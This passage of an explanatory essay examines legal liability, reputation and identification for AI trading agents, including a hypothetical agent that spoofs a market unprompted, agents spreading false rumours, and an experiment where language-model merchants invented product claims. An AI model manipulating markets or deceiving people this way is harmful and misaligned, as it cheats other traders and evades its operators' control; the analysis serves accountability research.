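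Rival traders cannot correct a false outcome, but they can make detection more likely, because those who lose have a reason to investigate. Weather enthusiasts noticed the Paris jump the same day. King & Spalding describes "watchdog" accounts that flag suspiciously timed bets, though perhaps only so that others can copy the bets.

Much of what a manipulator could gain from false news depends on how rivals' agents work. Agents that all trust the same feed would push the price further in the manipulator's favour. Wang and Saxena found that having several agents debate a story did little good, and false posts still succeeded 74% of the time. When a single trading agent made the final decision after hearing from the others, the rate fell to 9%. Traders who used this design could profit by betting against the agents that had been fooled, and as more traders did so, false posts would become less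 profitable for manipulators.

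## Who is liable when an AI trader manipulates a market and nobody intended it?

The agent's scheme in the earlier calculation was profitable mainly because its operator faced a $50,000 fine instead of a $1 million sanction. The penalty an operator would actually face depends on whom the law can hold responsible. Several parties may be candidates, because a customer, a trading firm, a broker and a model developer can all be involved in one order.

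### Following one trade

Suppose Nadia, from the earlier example, gives $50,000 to a small company called Larch, which runs AI traders for a few hundred customers. She asks only for good returns. Larch built its agent on a large developer's language model, and a broker passes the agent's orders to the exchange.

One afternoon the agent places orders to sell 400,000 shares of a little-traded company, just above the market price of $10. This frightens other traders, and within minutes investors have sold 1 million shares at an average of $9. The agent buys 50,000 of these for Larch's customers and cancels its own sell orders, and the price returns to $10. The sellers have lost $1 million. Larch's customers have gained $50,000, of which Nadia's share is a few hundred dollars, and unrelated buyers have gained the other $950,000. Nobody at any of the companies planned this or knew about it.

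Nadia is probably not liable. She did not intend the trade, and trusting a company that sells this service is hardly reckless. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but Larch is an independent business, and customers are rarely liable for the wrongs of a business they hire. Even if she chose Larch carelessly, American and British courts seldom let people recover purely financial losses from a stranger who was merely negligent. This limit also protects the other defendants from negligence suits by the sellers, but not from regulators.

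Larch placed the orders, and a European regulator could fine it without proving intent. An American regulator would usually have to show that somebody at Larch acted intentionally or recklessly. Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault at a crypto exchange let one firm's program sell at about 250 times the market price. The judges looked at what the programmer had known. That approach makes sense for a program with fixed rules, but Larch's engineers might know nothing about a strategy that their agent worked out later.

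Larch's responsibility for its employees adds little, because no employee broke the rules. Its duty to supervise may matter more. America's securities statute penalises firms for failing to supervise another person who breaks the law, so it again leaves out software. The CFTC's supervision rule is broader because it covers how a registered firm handles customers' accounts, whether or not anyone else committed a violation. Larch would therefore be more exposed to liability if it had traded futures.

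Negligence looks easier to prove than intent, since it requires only a failure to take reasonable care. But Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, doubts that regulators can set the right standard. Trading programs act on guesses about the market, so even carefully written ones sometimes go wrong. A lenient standard would let firms take large risks, while a strict one would create more violations than regulators could pursue, and they would probably punish only the worst. Yadav adds that firms might trade more riskily to earn back the money they spent on precautions. The argument is stronger for accidental crashes than for spoofing, because Larch could have tested the agent for spoofing in a simulated market before releasing it.

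The broker has more money than Larch, and the SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to keep reasonable controls on the orders they send to exchanges. A disclaimer like Robinhood's does not bind the SEC. But if the agent's orders were within sensible limits and the broker normally investigates unusual cancellations, it has probably complied. The case against it would be much stronger if it had noticed the same pattern the week before and done nothing.

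The developer did not willfully help anyone break the law, and prosecutors could not convict even Thakkar, who had written a function plainly useful for spoofing. Product liability, however, does not require intent. Ayres and Balkin compare a harmful model to a badly designed product, which courts assess by weighing its risks against its usefulness (*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, 2024). If one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each would owe a duty that fits its role. Ayres and Balkin apply this approach to models that defame people. The designers of those models have duties that include choosing training data carefully, using filters, testing thoroughly and updating the model regularly, and a warning to users does not excuse a careless design.

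By analogy, a developer might have to test whether its model spoofs when asked to make a profit. But product liability normally covers injuries and damaged property, and the sellers lost only money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product but still excludes purely financial loss. In many American states, the sellers would also have to show that a safer design was available. Byrd's experiments suggest this could be hard to show, because the agents he discouraged from spoofing still cost other traders a great deal.

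Nobody can sue the agent itself, since neither American nor European law treats software as a person. Since January 2026, a California statute has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Sellers who sue would still have to show that the defendant owed them a duty.

Other traders may share some of the blame, because the price fell so far only when their programs reacted to the fake orders. Courts often reduce the damages a defendant owes if someone else contributed to the harm. Yadav describes a faulty Goldman Sachs program that bought about 800,000 option contracts in 17 minutes while other traders kept selling to it, even though something was obviously wrong. But it is hard to say what a trading program should do in that situation, because prices can fall even further if many programs stop trading at once.

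### When the defendant cannot pay

Larch is the easiest of these defendants to reach, but it may not have $1 million. Someone is judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such people take too few precautions, because they have no financial reason to care about harm beyond what they own.

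Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that Larch's agent causes a $1 million loss, and that $30,000 of testing would reduce the chance to 2%. Testing would save investors $80,000 a year on average. Under strict liability, a firm with $2 million would save the same $80,000, so it would pay for the tests. A firm with $200,000 can lose no more than that, so testing would save it only $16,000, which is less than the tests cost.

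A negligence rule does slightly better here, because a firm that tests its agent properly owes nothing if the agent still causes harm. Testing therefore removes the firm's whole 10% risk.

| Larch's assets | Saved by testing under strict liability | Saved by testing under negligence | Worth $30,000 to Larch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 | No |
| $350,000 | $28,000 | $35,000 | Only under negligence |
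| $2 million | $80,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

These figures assume that investigators always trace the harm to Larch. If they did so only half the time, the savings would halve, and the firm with $350,000 would not test under either rule.

Larch could also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by putting each agent into a separate company with $10,000, withdrawing the profits every week, and letting a company fail if its agent caused trouble. Courts sometimes make owners who abuse companies in this way pay, but only reluctantly, and the sellers would first have to identify the owners.

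Large firms can be judgment-proof too. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a big American trading firm, flooded the market with orders for about half an hour and nearly bankrupted the firm. Yadav reports that the value of trading on three exchanges was $11.8 billion higher in that half hour than on the previous day. A firm that knows even a minor mistake could ruin it may decide it has little to lose by taking larger risks.

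### Agents with no identifiable owner

An AI trader could in principle operate with nobody running it. Anyone who knows a crypto wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend its contents, and a program can store a key as easily as a person can. Someone could give an agent a funded wallet, let it rent its own computing power, and then disappear.

There is no reliable public count of ownerless AI traders in late 2026, and well-documented cases are hard to find. A blockchain records a wallet's payments, but not whether a person, a simple bot or an AI agent made them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who writes that AI agents already make transactions without a person's approval, sometimes with no identifiable human responsible, but this is weak evidence of how common such agents are. Truth Terminal, probably the best-known AI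 agent with crypto holdings, had tokens worth more than $1 million in late 2024, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, was publicly known.

Hidden owners are probably a more common problem than agents with no owner, because most people who set up a trading agent want its profits. They have to move the money somewhere they can spend it, which gives investigators a trail. An agent might still become ownerless by accident if its operator died or lost interest while it had enough money to keep running.

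Rajagopalan points out that for two thousand years the law has given legal personality to non-human entities, including companies, rivers, Hindu idols and Islamic endowments (waqfs). But these entities have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace.

American courts have so far looked for people who control the software. In 2023 a federal court treated Ooki DAO, a crypto trading platform that its token holders governed by voting, as a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and ordered it to pay about $644,000. That approach would not work for an AI trader that no group governs by voting. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not use sanctions law to block certain code in the crypto service Tornado Cash, because nobody owned that code or could change it.

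If Larch's trade had come from an ownerless agent, the sellers could recover money only from the agent's wallet. They might be able to do so if it held dollar-backed crypto tokens, because some companies that issue these tokens can freeze them, but the agent might hold other assets.

### Replacing the intent requirement

*Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (Fletcher, 2021) proposes judging algorithms by how much they harm the market instead of by scienter, the legal term for a culpable state of mind. Fletcher argues that punishment must be certain to deter, but an algorithm cannot legally form scienter, and it is often nearly impossible to establish what the person behind it intended. The current law may therefore encourage people to use algorithms to hide manipulation. Fletcher doubts that greater transparency would be enough. *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Fletcher, 2018) suggests counting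 trades as harmful only if they both make markets less efficient and undermine their integrity.

Larch would clearly be liable under this test. The price fell by 10% without any news and then recovered, so for a few minutes it was a poor guide to the company's value. But honest traders can have the same effect. A pension fund's large sale may push a price just as far, and a market maker that cancels its quotes during a panic makes the panic worse. Yadav notes that honest programs may send and cancel many orders because this is the cheapest way to get a good price. If these firms risked a penalty whenever a price jumped, they would probably offer to trade fewer shares or charge more, at ordinary investors' expense. Liability would also depend on luck, since the agent's fake orders would have done no harm if everyone had ignored them.

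Someone would also have to prove that Larch's agent caused the fall. In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, a summary of their paper with Wolf-Georg Ringe, Azzutti and Stiehl warn that both intent and causation may stop working as legal concepts when nobody can fully explain or predict an agent's behaviour. A harm test solves only the problem of intent, and causation may be just as serious a problem in a market full of agents that react to one another.

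In December 2023 Senator Mark Warner introduced a compromise, the FAIRR Act. It would have made people who deploy an AI system liable for its violations of securities law without proof of scienter, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent those violations. Rauterberg describes this as essentially a negligence standard. Larch could defend itself by showing that it had tested the agent for spoofing and monitored its orders. If Nadia counted as having deployed the agent at all, she could say that she had chosen a reputable company.

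The bill would have protected careful market makers better than a harm test. But it would have left courts to decide how much care is reasonable, which Yadav thinks is very hard to get right. A dishonest firm could also have run a weak test just to show a judge evidence of care. Congress did not pass the bill before it lapsed in January 2025. Rauterberg expects securities law to move in this general direction anyway, with more rules that apply in advance and milder sanctions for harmful trading that nobody intended.

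Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people who design and use the program would have to take reasonable care, even where a human trader would be liable only for recklessness or worse. A court could then presume that Larch's agent meant to frighten the sellers, and it would ask whether Larch and the developer had taken reasonable care. They argue that the law requires proof of a guilty mind mainly to protect people's freedom and to avoid discouraging innocent conduct, and a program has no freedom to protect.

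That reasoning is less convincing when the penalty falls on people, who may avoid useful trading for fear of it. The rule would also treat similar people differently. A customer who carelessly placed misleading orders by hand would escape an American manipulation charge, while one whose AI agent placed the same orders might not. Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent, but this does not explain why using one should raise the duty.

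*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) offers a more flexible version, in which courts would weigh several factors to decide whether an AI system's conduct counts as intentional for a particular purpose. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, courts could then assign responsibility to developers, deployers, integrators or users. Each of these parties would have a reason to blame the others.

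No American legislature or court appears to have adopted any of these tests for AI traders by late 2026. The nearest equivalent is Europe's civil ban on market manipulation, which already applies without proof of intent.

### Making sure that somebody pays

Strict liability would make Larch pay for the sellers' losses however careful it had been. Yadav objects that trading firms cannot plan for this liability because they cannot estimate losses that may spread across several markets in seconds. A toy manufacturer that expects 5% of its toys to be faulty, by contrast, can set money aside.

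Compulsory insurance would at least provide the money to pay damages. With $200,000 in assets, Larch would not choose to buy full cover, because it would cost about $100,000 a year, ignoring the insurer's own costs, while an uninsured Larch would lose only $20,000 a year on average. If the law required cover, an insurer that could check whether an agent had been tested would charge about $20,000 for a tested agent and $100,000 for an untested one. Larch would then save $80,000 in premiums by spending $30,000 on testing, just as a rich firm would save $80,000 in expected damages. But if the insurer could not check, it would charge the same for both agents, and Larch would have no reason to test.

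Insurers have little experience with AI traders to base premiums on. They also usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so the sellers might get nothing if somebody at Larch turned out to have wanted the trade. An ownerless agent would have no reason to buy a policy unless an exchange required one.

Yadav has proposed that exchanges and other trading venues pay into a common fund, modelled on America's bank deposit insurance. Markets Media reports that a payout would come first from the reserve of the venue at fault and then from the general reserve, so the venues would have a reason to monitor one another. The fund could compensate the sellers even if Larch went bankrupt. But the venues would probably pass the cost on to honest traders, while Larch's owners kept whatever they had already withdrawn. Neither the fund nor compulsory insurance for AI traders seems to have become law.

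Law professor Tom Lin would instead adjust existing penalties, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*. Brokers and asset managers would face heavier penalties for misconduct involving AI, with leniency for firms that had tried to prevent it. Lin compares this to the "culpability score" that American courts use when sentencing companies. The change would require no new statute, but critics think similar violations might get very different penalties. Increasing a fine would also have no effect on a company that already could not pay the smaller one.

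A named individual has a career to lose as well as money. *Trading and Procurement Agents*, part of a campaign for what its organisers call API liability, considers a trading agent that places and cancels large orders, much as Larch's did. The firm would have to designate a responsible person, such as its head of trading, and every order would carry that person's digital authorisation. The head of trading would answer for the agent's behaviour without approving each order, and so would presumably insist on strict limits and a way to switch the agent off.

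This would give someone at Larch a reason to be careful even if the company had no money. But Larch might name a junior employee with little power over the agent and little to lose. It also seems unfair to punish a head of trading who took every sensible precaution, and if precautions are a defence, the proposal becomes another negligence rule. Britain's Senior Managers Regime already does something similar for the financial industry. It makes named executives answerable for their areas of a firm, and regulators can penalise those who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a violation. The regime does not cover customers who run agents at home.

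### Giving the agent something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The main aim is to prevent a violent conflict between people and future AI systems with different goals. In the paper's model, one side can gain 5,000 by attacking while the other remains peaceful, whereas each side gains only 3 from a fair exchange of goods or services. But if they keep trading, after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than it would have from an attack. An AI system can't rely on these gains if its owner can take its earnings or delete it.

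The same rights would allow a court to punish an AI system by fining it or banning it from some kinds of business, with small penalties for small violations. Salib and Goldstein argue that without rights, an AI system has nothing to gain by following the rules or to lose by breaking them. If Larch's agent had $2 million of its own and valued its future profits, it would have a reason to leave the sellers alone.

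Current trading agents may not value such things. An agent trained to increase its customers' wealth might be indifferent to a fine it had to pay itself, and the agents in the simulated town usually reoffended soon after being sanctioned. Salib and Goldstein are writing about systems that make long-term plans, and they expect rights to have little effect on the risk from weaker ones. A poor agent would also be as judgment-proof as a poor company.

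*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) argues against legal personhood for AI, partly because it would shield large companies from liability. A firm could set up an AI system as a separate legal person, let it take risks the firm would not be comfortable taking itself, and let it fail. Larch could then tell the sellers to sue its agent. Brakel also notes that an AI system can make thousands of near-identical copies of itself, which would make it unclear which copies should pay. Rajagopalan objects that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, because what matters is whether the authorities can enforce the law against someone.

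Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and a sponsor of Idaho's law gave individual accountability as one of the reasons.

Argentina's government wants to go further than any of these states would allow. In May 2026 President Javier Milei submitted a bill to create a new type of company for AI-run businesses (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026). The bill still required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, 2026). If Larch were such a company, the sellers could pursue the promoter's own money, which they normally could not do with the owner of a limited company.

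It is unclear whether that protection will survive. On a visit to New York in September, Milei promised "limited liability" for AI companies, according to El Mostrador (2026). Experts in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that the plan would turn Argentina into a laboratory of artificial impunity. The proposal was still a bill on 27 September.

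## Can an AI trader have a reputation to lose?

A fine does not deter someone who cannot pay it, but that person can still lose future business because of a bad reputation. On most exchanges, traders cannot see who placed an order, so they cannot avoid trading with a known cheat. A trader's reputation is valuable because brokers, employers and clients can refuse to work with one.

### What a good name is worth

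Economists model reputation as a repeated game, in which people face the same choice many times and respond to what others did before. A trader who cares only about money stays honest if

G < p × L × δ / (1 − δ)

Here G is the gain from cheating once, p is the chance that others find out, and L is the income the trader would then lose every year. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar next year is worth to the trader today, in dollars. The fraction δ / (1 − δ) is today's value of a dollar received every year forever, starting next year.

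Suppose a trader earns $200,000 a year and could earn only $80,000 elsewhere after getting caught cheating, so L is $120,000. If δ is 0.9, the fraction is 9 and the good name is worth $1.08 million. With a 10% chance of getting caught, cheating once costs $108,000 on average, so a gain of $50,000 is not worth it. But a trader who expects to leave the industry soon cares less about the future. If δ is 0.3, the average cost of cheating falls to about $5,100.

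Now suppose an AI trader earns the same $200,000, and its operator can start an identical copy under a new name for $50. The operator still has the software and can keep earning with it, so exposure costs only $50. With the same 10% chance of getting caught, any gain above $5 makes cheating worthwhile.

### What happens when names are free

Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem for early internet communities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both are honest, each earns 1, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the honest player loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before, and newcomers replace some of the players every round.

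If players cannot change their names, they can deter cheating by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. If they can change names freely, this punishment fails, because a player can cheat, take a new name and be trusted again as a newcomer. Such a player earns 2 every round, while honest players earn 1. The others could threaten to stop cooperating after any cheating, but then one malicious player or accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

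A more robust solution is to let established players exploit newcomers some of the time. If a tenth of the players leave each round, and newcomers are exploited in about 58% of their meetings with established players, a cheat who returns under a new name loses as much as the cheating gained. The community then loses about 5% of what it could have earned. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better, so a community that lets people change their names has to treat honest newcomers with some distrust.

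A broker could make an agent's name costly to replace by giving every new agent low trading limits for three months. If the limits cost an agent $20,000 in profit, an operator who was caught cheating and started again under a new name would lose that much. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected loss would be $2,000, which would deter cheating for smaller gains. Honest newcomers would also lose $20,000. An entry fee large enough to deter rich operators would keep out poor ones. A deposit that operators lose if they cheat would be fairer, but somebody would have to decide who cheated. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a drawback on the internet, though exchanges already make such decisions.

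### When is it still the same agent?

A person who changes their name is still the same person. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no lasting body or biometric feature, so a system that identifies agents has to check the running program and link it to a person or organisation. Even the program is hard to identify, because an operator can change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the instructions or the account.

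*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests rules for when an AI keeps its ID and when it gets a new one. Each instance, roughly one chat session with its own user and history, would have an ID. An instance that the user saves and reloads would keep its ID, since its past is still relevant. If a user splits a session into two branches, each would get a new ID linked to the original. A model that is trained further would get a new system identifier linked to the old one. The paper acknowledges that a user could avoid these links by copying an old session's text into a new one.

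For a trader, the best rule depends on what the record is for.

| What changes | Does the old record still predict behaviour? | If the change clears the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Only partly | A little retraining gives a cheat a fresh start |
| Instructions | Often not | Editing one sentence does the same |
| Operator | Only if the new one uses it in the same way | A cheat can transfer the agent to a friend |
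| Account | Yes | A banned agent can return the next day |

A broker that wants to predict what an agent will do should look at the record of that combination of model and instructions. But a record deters cheating only if it stays with the operator whenever the model or instructions change, so the broker probably needs both kinds of record. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes something close to this, treating the program's code as the agent's identity and using biometrics to tie it to an operator. A broker could then detect that somebody had swapped the code. Without the link to the operator, changing a single line of code would give the agent a new identity with no history.

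### An experiment with dishonest merchants

So far the operator has been the one with a reputation to protect. An agent might also protect its own reputation if a bad score hurts something it is trying to achieve. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on language models that sold goods in a simulated marketplace.

In the main test, thirty merchants competed over six rounds to sell products from real brand catalogues. Each merchant saw some of a product's true features and wrote a listing, which might include invented features such as "fully waterproof". The platform had no access to the true features and based its star ratings only on customers' complaints, some of which were mistaken. It lowered a merchant's rating when the complaint rate exceeded the usual rate of mistaken complaints. Merchants with low ratings sold less.

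Telling the merchants to be honest did little. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false. The rating penalty alone also did almost nothing. It worked only when the researchers added a short note after a merchant's rating fell, reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them.

With the penalty and a lasting version of the note, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two most dishonest models, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. When the note disappeared after each round, merchants started lying again once their ratings recovered. When merchants were told in every prompt that lies would reduce their reputation and sales, about half of the claims they added were still false.

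A version of the note that appeared every round made merchants more honest even when lying carried no penalty, so the wording may have worked partly as an instruction. This casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. At most, the experiment shows that an operator can build an agent that responds to its reputation, but an operator who profits from manipulation would leave the note out.

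There are other reasons to be cautious about applying this to trading. The merchants could not change their names, and all four models are well behind the best current ones. A buyer can also see that a coat leaks and complain, but Ana, who sold to the spoofer in the earlier example, may never know that anyone cheated her. An exchange would therefore have to base its ratings on alerts from its own surveillance.

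If an exchange did this, two details of the penalty would be useful. An honest merchant kept all its sales when the platform ignored the usual rate of mistaken complaints, but only 89% when it counted every complaint. Market makers, who cancel orders constantly, would need similar protection from false alerts. The platform also punished highly rated merchants more severely, on the assumption that customers scrutinised them less. A trader with a long clean record might likewise find it easier to hide manipulation.

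### How an AI agent could get an ID

An AI trader can have a reputation to lose only if its operator cannot easily replace its name. Several groups have proposed agent identifiers, which are persistent, checkable labels that tie an agent's actions to that agent and to a responsible person.

Under the proposal in *IDs for AI Systems*, the company that runs the agent would issue the label:

1. The company gives each instance a unique identifier. It attaches or links to information such as the system's documentation, past incidents and the IDs of any agents the instance created.
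2. It signs the ID digitally, so that others can detect a forgery, and the agent sends the ID with every request, such as an order to a broker.
3. The broker checks the signature and decides whether to deal with the agent.
4. If the agent misbehaves, the broker blocks it and reports the ID to the company, which can read its logs, shut it down and notify the user.

The signature proves who issued the ID, but not that the information in it is accurate. It also doesn't necessarily reveal the user's real name, although the company may know it. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, in areas such as large financial transactions. They would let services restrict agents without IDs, but not exclude them.

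Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat linking an agent to a person or company as a separate step called identity binding. Someone verifies the person's or company's identity, then connects it to the agent. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when the law requires. *AICID* (2026), a similar proposal for AI systems that write scientific papers, would require every registered system to have a verified human operator.

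An ID could also carry certificates, such as one stating that someone had tested the agent for spoofing. But a certificate's value depends on who issues it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe were less trustworthy than websites without one. A certifier paid by trading firms might also attract the less trustworthy ones.

In South, Marro and colleagues (2025), *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, the user signs the most important document. The proposal builds on OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with" buttons. If Nadia connected an agent to her own brokerage account, it would work like this:

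1. Nadia logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token, a small digital document, with information about her.
2. She registers the agent, which gets a token describing what it is.
3. She signs a third token that refers to the other two, states what the agent may do and says when the permission expires.
4. The broker checks all three before accepting an order.
5. If something goes wrong, Nadia can revoke the permission, and the broker has proof that she gave it.

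This proves that Nadia authorised the agent, but not that she wanted it to spoof. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that current identity protocols leave a gap in legal attribution, and finding Nadia does not settle whether she is liable. The strength of the link also depends on the first step. South and colleagues would accept an email account in some settings, but such an account is a pseudonym that is very easy to create and replace.

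America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually turn ideas like these into common practice. In February its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking how to tie an agent's identity to a human's and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

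The work is still at an early stage. In November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed a draft project description as a future step. The planned project covers agents inside organisations and initially leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which would worry a broker most. Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, said in August that the government's own agencies had no unified way to identify AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

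Blockchain registries don't need a company or government to issue an agent's name. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, has one registry for agents' identities, another for feedback about them and a third for outside checks on their work. Anyone with a crypto wallet can register an agent. If an agent misbehaves, other users can leave bad feedback that its operator cannot delete. But the operator can abandon the name and register another for a small fee, or sell a well-rated agent to someone else. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as a draft with limited use in early 2026.

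### The identifiers finance already has

Financial regulators have spent years on a similar problem, and their identifiers are compulsory for many trades.

A legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. Accredited issuers check the applicant against official records, and anyone can look up the holder's registered name and address, and often its parent company. Since 2018, European rules have in practice required companies to have one to trade shares. Ordinary individuals and software cannot get one.

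In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail records orders in shares and listed options. The SEC required this database after the flash crash. It gives each customer a code that stays the same across brokers. Customers include account holders and anyone else the broker allows to give instructions for an account. In February 2025 the SEC let brokers stop sending most individual customers' names and addresses to the database, so investigators with a code have to ask the broker who the customer is.

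European order records include a code for each algorithm a trading firm uses to decide what to buy or how to carry out an order. The firm chooses the code, must use it consistently and may not reuse it for another algorithm. Investigators can therefore separate one algorithm's orders from everything else the firm did.

### Tracing one suspicious order

Suppose a regulator wants to know who was behind one of the large sell orders from Larch, the small company in the earlier example that runs AI traders for customers.

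| Identifier | What the regulator finds | Next step towards a person | Where the trail may stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal entity identifier | Larch's registered name | Look up its directors and owners | An empty company with a hired director |
| US customer code | The account holder and anyone allowed to give instructions | Ask the broker for names | Someone who lent their name |
| EU algorithm code | The algorithm that chose the order | Ask Larch who was responsible for it | Larch's own poor records |
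| ID from the company running the agent | The instance and its related agents | Ask that company for the user's details | An agent that the user runs alone |
| Delegation token | The user who signed it | Ask the identity provider who that is | A throwaway email account |
| ERC-8004 registration | A crypto wallet | Follow the money to an exchange that checks identities | A wallet that never cashes out |

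On an American or European share market, existing identifiers will usually lead to a person or company more reliably than the new ones. The new ones would mainly help by showing which agent acted. That matters most when a customer connects their own agent to a broker. In Europe, the algorithm code covers decisions made inside the trading firm, so the record would identify Nadia but not her agent. The American customer code would also leave her agent unidentified. A regulator could punish her but could not easily find other customers whose agents had the same fault.

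### Stolen keys and long chains

Anyone who steals an agent's digital key can trade in its name, and a guilty operator can falsely claim that this happened. In September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity tokens from misuse. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes credentials that each work for only one transaction, after a check that the agent still has permission, so a thief could do much less with a stolen one. *IDs for AI Systems* warns against relying on an ID as the only evidence, so investigators should also check who received the profits.

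Delegation creates a different problem. Nadia might authorise one agent, which hires a second to do research, and the second might ask a third to post a false rumour. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys credentials that prevent each agent from passing on more authority than it received. If every agent also records who hired it, investigators can trace the rumour back to Nadia. This works well when each step goes through a service that requires credentials, such as a broker, but not when the last agent posts on a website that doesn't require them.

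### Many accounts and venues that do not ask

An operator with 200 accounts can give each agent its own clean record. The 87% chance of catching at least one of 200 attempts, calculated earlier, deters the operator only if investigators can link the attempts in time. They can do this with a customer code that works across brokers, or with separate agent IDs if all the IDs lead to the same operator.

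The operator could instead pay other people to open accounts and lend them. *IDs for AI Systems* acknowledges that lending is hard to prevent, though lenders would risk their own reputations. Every lender could also become a witness, like the accomplices Hanson's saboteur would need.

None of this works on an exchange that does not check its customers' identities. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home also has no company to issue an ID. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Such a service would help honest users, but unless it checked who they were, manipulators could also get as many IDs as they wanted. Regulators may still identify the operator when the profits reach an exchange that checks identities, though possibly months after the trade.

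### Can a trader be accountable and private?

If everyone could see which agent placed each order, rivals could copy its strategy and thieves could choose the richest targets. Honest traders therefore have good reasons to object to public identifiers.

Friedman and Resnick proposed once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, which would let a person keep only one trusted name in a market without revealing who they are. They explained the cryptography with an envelope:

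1. A trader writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside.
2. An intermediary checks that this person has not already received a name, then signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet. The trader opens the envelope and can now prove that the name is valid.

The intermediary knows that the trader has a name but not which one. If the trader cheats, the market can ban that name without exposing the trader's identity. The trader cannot get another name, and so cannot escape a bad reputation by starting over. This works provided that the intermediary can tell people apart and nobody lends their name to someone else.

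But a prosecutor could not find out who the trader was either. That may be acceptable in a chess club, where a ban is the worst punishment anyway, but in a financial market it would mean giving up fines and prison to protect privacy. A better compromise is for an intermediary to keep the real names and reveal them only under a court order. Traders would then have to trust the intermediary to protect the list, which would be a target for thieves.

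## What can exchanges, brokers and regulators prevent in advance?

An exchange that cannot identify or punish a manipulator can still refuse to offer a contract, reject an order or halt trading. These measures work even on an agent with no reputation to lose and no fear of penalties, because they remove the opportunity to manipulate. They also hinder honest traders, and that harm matters as much as the manipulation they prevent.

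### Refusing to list a contract

If no exchange offers a bet, nobody can win it by fixing the outcome. Macey and Enriques (2026) argue in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* that exchanges and the CFTC should keep out "corruption-prone event contracts". These pay out on events that a trader, or someone under the trader's influence, can materially change. Examples include a single baseball pitch, a late flight, a website outage and the words a chief executive uses on an earnings call. During one such call, the head of a large crypto exchange read out every word that people had bet on.

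Macey and Enriques borrow the idea from insurance law. In 1774 the British Parliament declared a life insurance policy void if the buyer had no interest in the insured person's life, since a stranger who held one would gain from an early death. The law removed a motive for murder rather than relying on prosecution afterwards. A listing rule likewise acts in advance, so no one has to prove what a trader intended. Proving intent is the main difficulty with an AI trader.

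Some outcomes are also hard to police. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that bettors could win. Pitchers often miss the strike zone, so one deliberate miss looks normal. The result of a whole game is much harder to rig because it depends on dozens of people.

The proposal is a presumption rather than a ban, so an exchange could overcome it by verifying the outcome independently, limiting positions or barring people who can affect the result from trading. Macey and Enriques are less worried about beauty pageants, where a few people could rig the result but others would probably notice. They would also allow bets on the Federal Reserve's interest rates because those bets are useful for hedging.

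The CFTC would not need a new statute, because exchanges are already allowed to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules that distinguish narrow outcomes that one person can influence from broad outcomes with objective settlement criteria.

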